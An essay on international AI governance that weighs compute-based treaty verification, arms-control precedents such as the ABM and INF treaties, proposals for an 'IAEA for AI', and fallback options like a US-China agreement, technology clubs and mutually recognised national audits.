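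How much a cheat could gain depends on how much it could hide. If a treaty requires states to declare every site with at least 10,000 H100s, a hidden site just below that size would need about three years to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations. Suppose another government discovers the run at the end and leaves the treaty. With a million H100s that it had kept for other work, and the same assumption of 10¹⁵ useful operations a second from each chip, it could match the run quickly:

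*time to catch up = 10²⁷ ÷ (1,000,000 × 10¹⁵) = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days*

This is partly reassuring. A state that has kept its chips loses little by waiting, so it can risk joining a treaty with a rival it does not trust. But the calculation leaves out better algorithms, which a cheating state could develop in secret and which might let it do far more with the same chips. It also assumes that two weeks is soon enough. A treaty that made members destroy their spare chips would remove this protection, which is a reason for drafters to prefer monitoring chips to scrapping them.

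A treaty also has to be compared with having no treaty, under which China can openly train whatever it likes. A treaty makes the United States worse off only if it restrains American companies more than it restrains Chinese ones, and inspectors could find out whether it does.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative is to develop AI as fast as possible while denying China the means to follow. They cite estimates that the West's hold over key supplies will last five to ten years, and they think good policy could make it last the full ten. Even if they are right, their plan includes no way to find out whether an American company has built an AI system it cannot control.

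### Have great powers ever given up something they could not replace?

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) take arms control for AI seriously but find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. If AI turns out to be decisive in war, it will have no substitute either, which is a reason to doubt that the leading states would consent to restrictions.

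The best-known restrictions mostly fit their claim:

| Agreement | What the major powers restricted | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Number and size of battleships | The battleships they kept, cruisers, submarines and aircraft |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germ weapons | Nuclear weapons |
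| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | The threat of retaliation |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft |

The 1972 treaty on missile defence is the most difficult case for them. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, later reduced to one, and banned developing defences based at sea, in the air or in space. Nothing else could shoot down an incoming missile. The threat of retaliation might persuade an enemy not to fire, but it would not save a city if the enemy fired anyway. But missile defences worked badly at the time, so the two governments gave up little. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it thought defences had become worth building.

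The claim holds up, but partly because its terms are vague. Once a government has agreed to give up a weapon, someone who looks hard enough can almost always find a substitute for it, and a technology that a government was willing to restrict tends to look less powerful in hindsight. There are also very few cases to test the claim against.

Applied to AI, the claim counts most heavily against a ban. If a treaty only capped the size of new training runs, each side would keep its existing models, as the nuclear powers kept their bombs when they stopped testing in the atmosphere. Whether those models are an adequate substitute for new ones depends on what the new ones could do, and a government that expects the next model to decide a war will not accept the cap.

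The claim also doesn't cover inspection by itself. New START let each side keep up to 1,550 deployed warheads, and inspectors checked the count. An AI treaty could likewise require audits of laboratories while limiting very little at first. That would be easier to accept, and inspectors would gain experience before governments had to rely on them for anything more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues do not conclude that governance is hopeless, but they see a strong precedent for only one multilateral arrangement, a non-proliferation treaty with added norms on how states use the technology. They doubt that such a treaty would work as well for AI as for nuclear weapons. Another possibility is an international monopoly, in which only one shared project may do the most dangerous work. Monitoring would be less invasive because inspectors would only need to check whether a large project existed outside the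 monopoly, not whether it was safe.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities and no country could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union refused because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. An international AI monopoly would face the same difficulty over who gives up what first, and the leading country would have the most to hand over.

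### Brundage's lesson from Iran

Even if the United States and China consented, inspectors could only tell them what was going on. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, observes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, but the country was bombed anyway. Agreement about the facts, Brundage argues, does not settle what to do about a state that refuses to follow the rules. Brundage nonetheless supports an AI agency and thinks computing would be easier to monitor than nuclear material, because one company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of advanced chips and another, ASML, supplies the essential machines.

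The facts get harder to establish as inspectors get closer to what matters. Inspectors could count centrifuges in Iran, but the United States and Israel disagreed about whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. Brundage expects a similar "last mile" problem in AI. An agency could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but would have much more trouble with the top thousand. It might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because the feature was slowing down the automation of AI research. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, which left time for diplomacy. Some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or less, though Brundage stresses that nobody knows.

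Great powers can also withdraw their consent later, or obstruct action against their allies. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, points to the American exit from the Iran deal and Russia's protection of Syria, and notes that there was no official OPCW investigation after the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil still argues that an AI agreement need not last forever. If its purpose is to give researchers time to make advanced AI safe, even ten years of decent compliance could be worth having. This is a sensible standard, provided that the research gets done in that time.

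### Settling for less

If the leading states refuse a global inspectorate, governments have three more modest arrangements to fall back on:

| Fallback | Why states might accept it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the United States and China | Each gets to inspect its main rival | Coverage of other countries, and a neutral inspector |
| Club that controls access to models, chips or markets | Members get technology or trade | Probably China, and any real hold over the club's leader |
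| National audits that other countries recognise | Secrets stay at home | An independent check on each government |

A two-state agreement would cover most of the leading laboratories, and the most intrusive inspections in the history of arms control have been between two rivals. Such an agreement is still a long way off. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Washington was making tentative approaches to Beijing about coordination on AI, including a possible hotline. A hotline would help in an emergency but would not allow inspections. A full agreement would be only as stable as relations between the two countries, as the collapse of inspections under New START showed. Companies could also move their work to a third country unless the two governments tracked their own companies' chips abroad. Other states would have to trust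 the two powers' account of the results.

Altman's forum is an example of a club, but the benefit it offers may lose its value. Lehane writes that OpenAI itself expects models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, to come closer to today's best and become widely available. A country that can download a model nearly as good as the best one has less reason to accept inspections in return for access to the best. Access to chips would provide longer-lasting leverage, at least until other countries can make their own.

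Members would also depend on Washington. SiliconANGLE reports that in June 2026 a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for a time. A government that had opened its data centres in exchange for access would want a guarantee that the United States could not cut it off for some unrelated reason, but a club led by the United States would have no obvious way to punish it for breaking that guarantee. Brookings Institution analysts cited in the same article want the G7 to take up the industry's offer only if the resulting agreement is enforceable. That is the right condition, but the G7 would have to apply it to the United States, its strongest member.

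Recognising national audits would require the least of governments, and the American accord already provides some of the auditors. A foreign regulator could accept their reports as Japan accepts the certificates Thailand issues for its own aircraft. But the regulator could not responsibly rely on a report without knowing what was tested and by what criteria, and American practice has not been open enough for that. In September 2026 ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework under which the government reviews advanced models.

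The audits would also have the weakness that allowed the Boeing 737 MAX to be certified, unless foreign regulators could repeat a sample of the tests. Anthropic's agreement with the European Commission suggests that such access can be negotiated. China and the United States would probably not accept each other's certificates, so the arrangement would be less useful between them than among countries that already trust each other.
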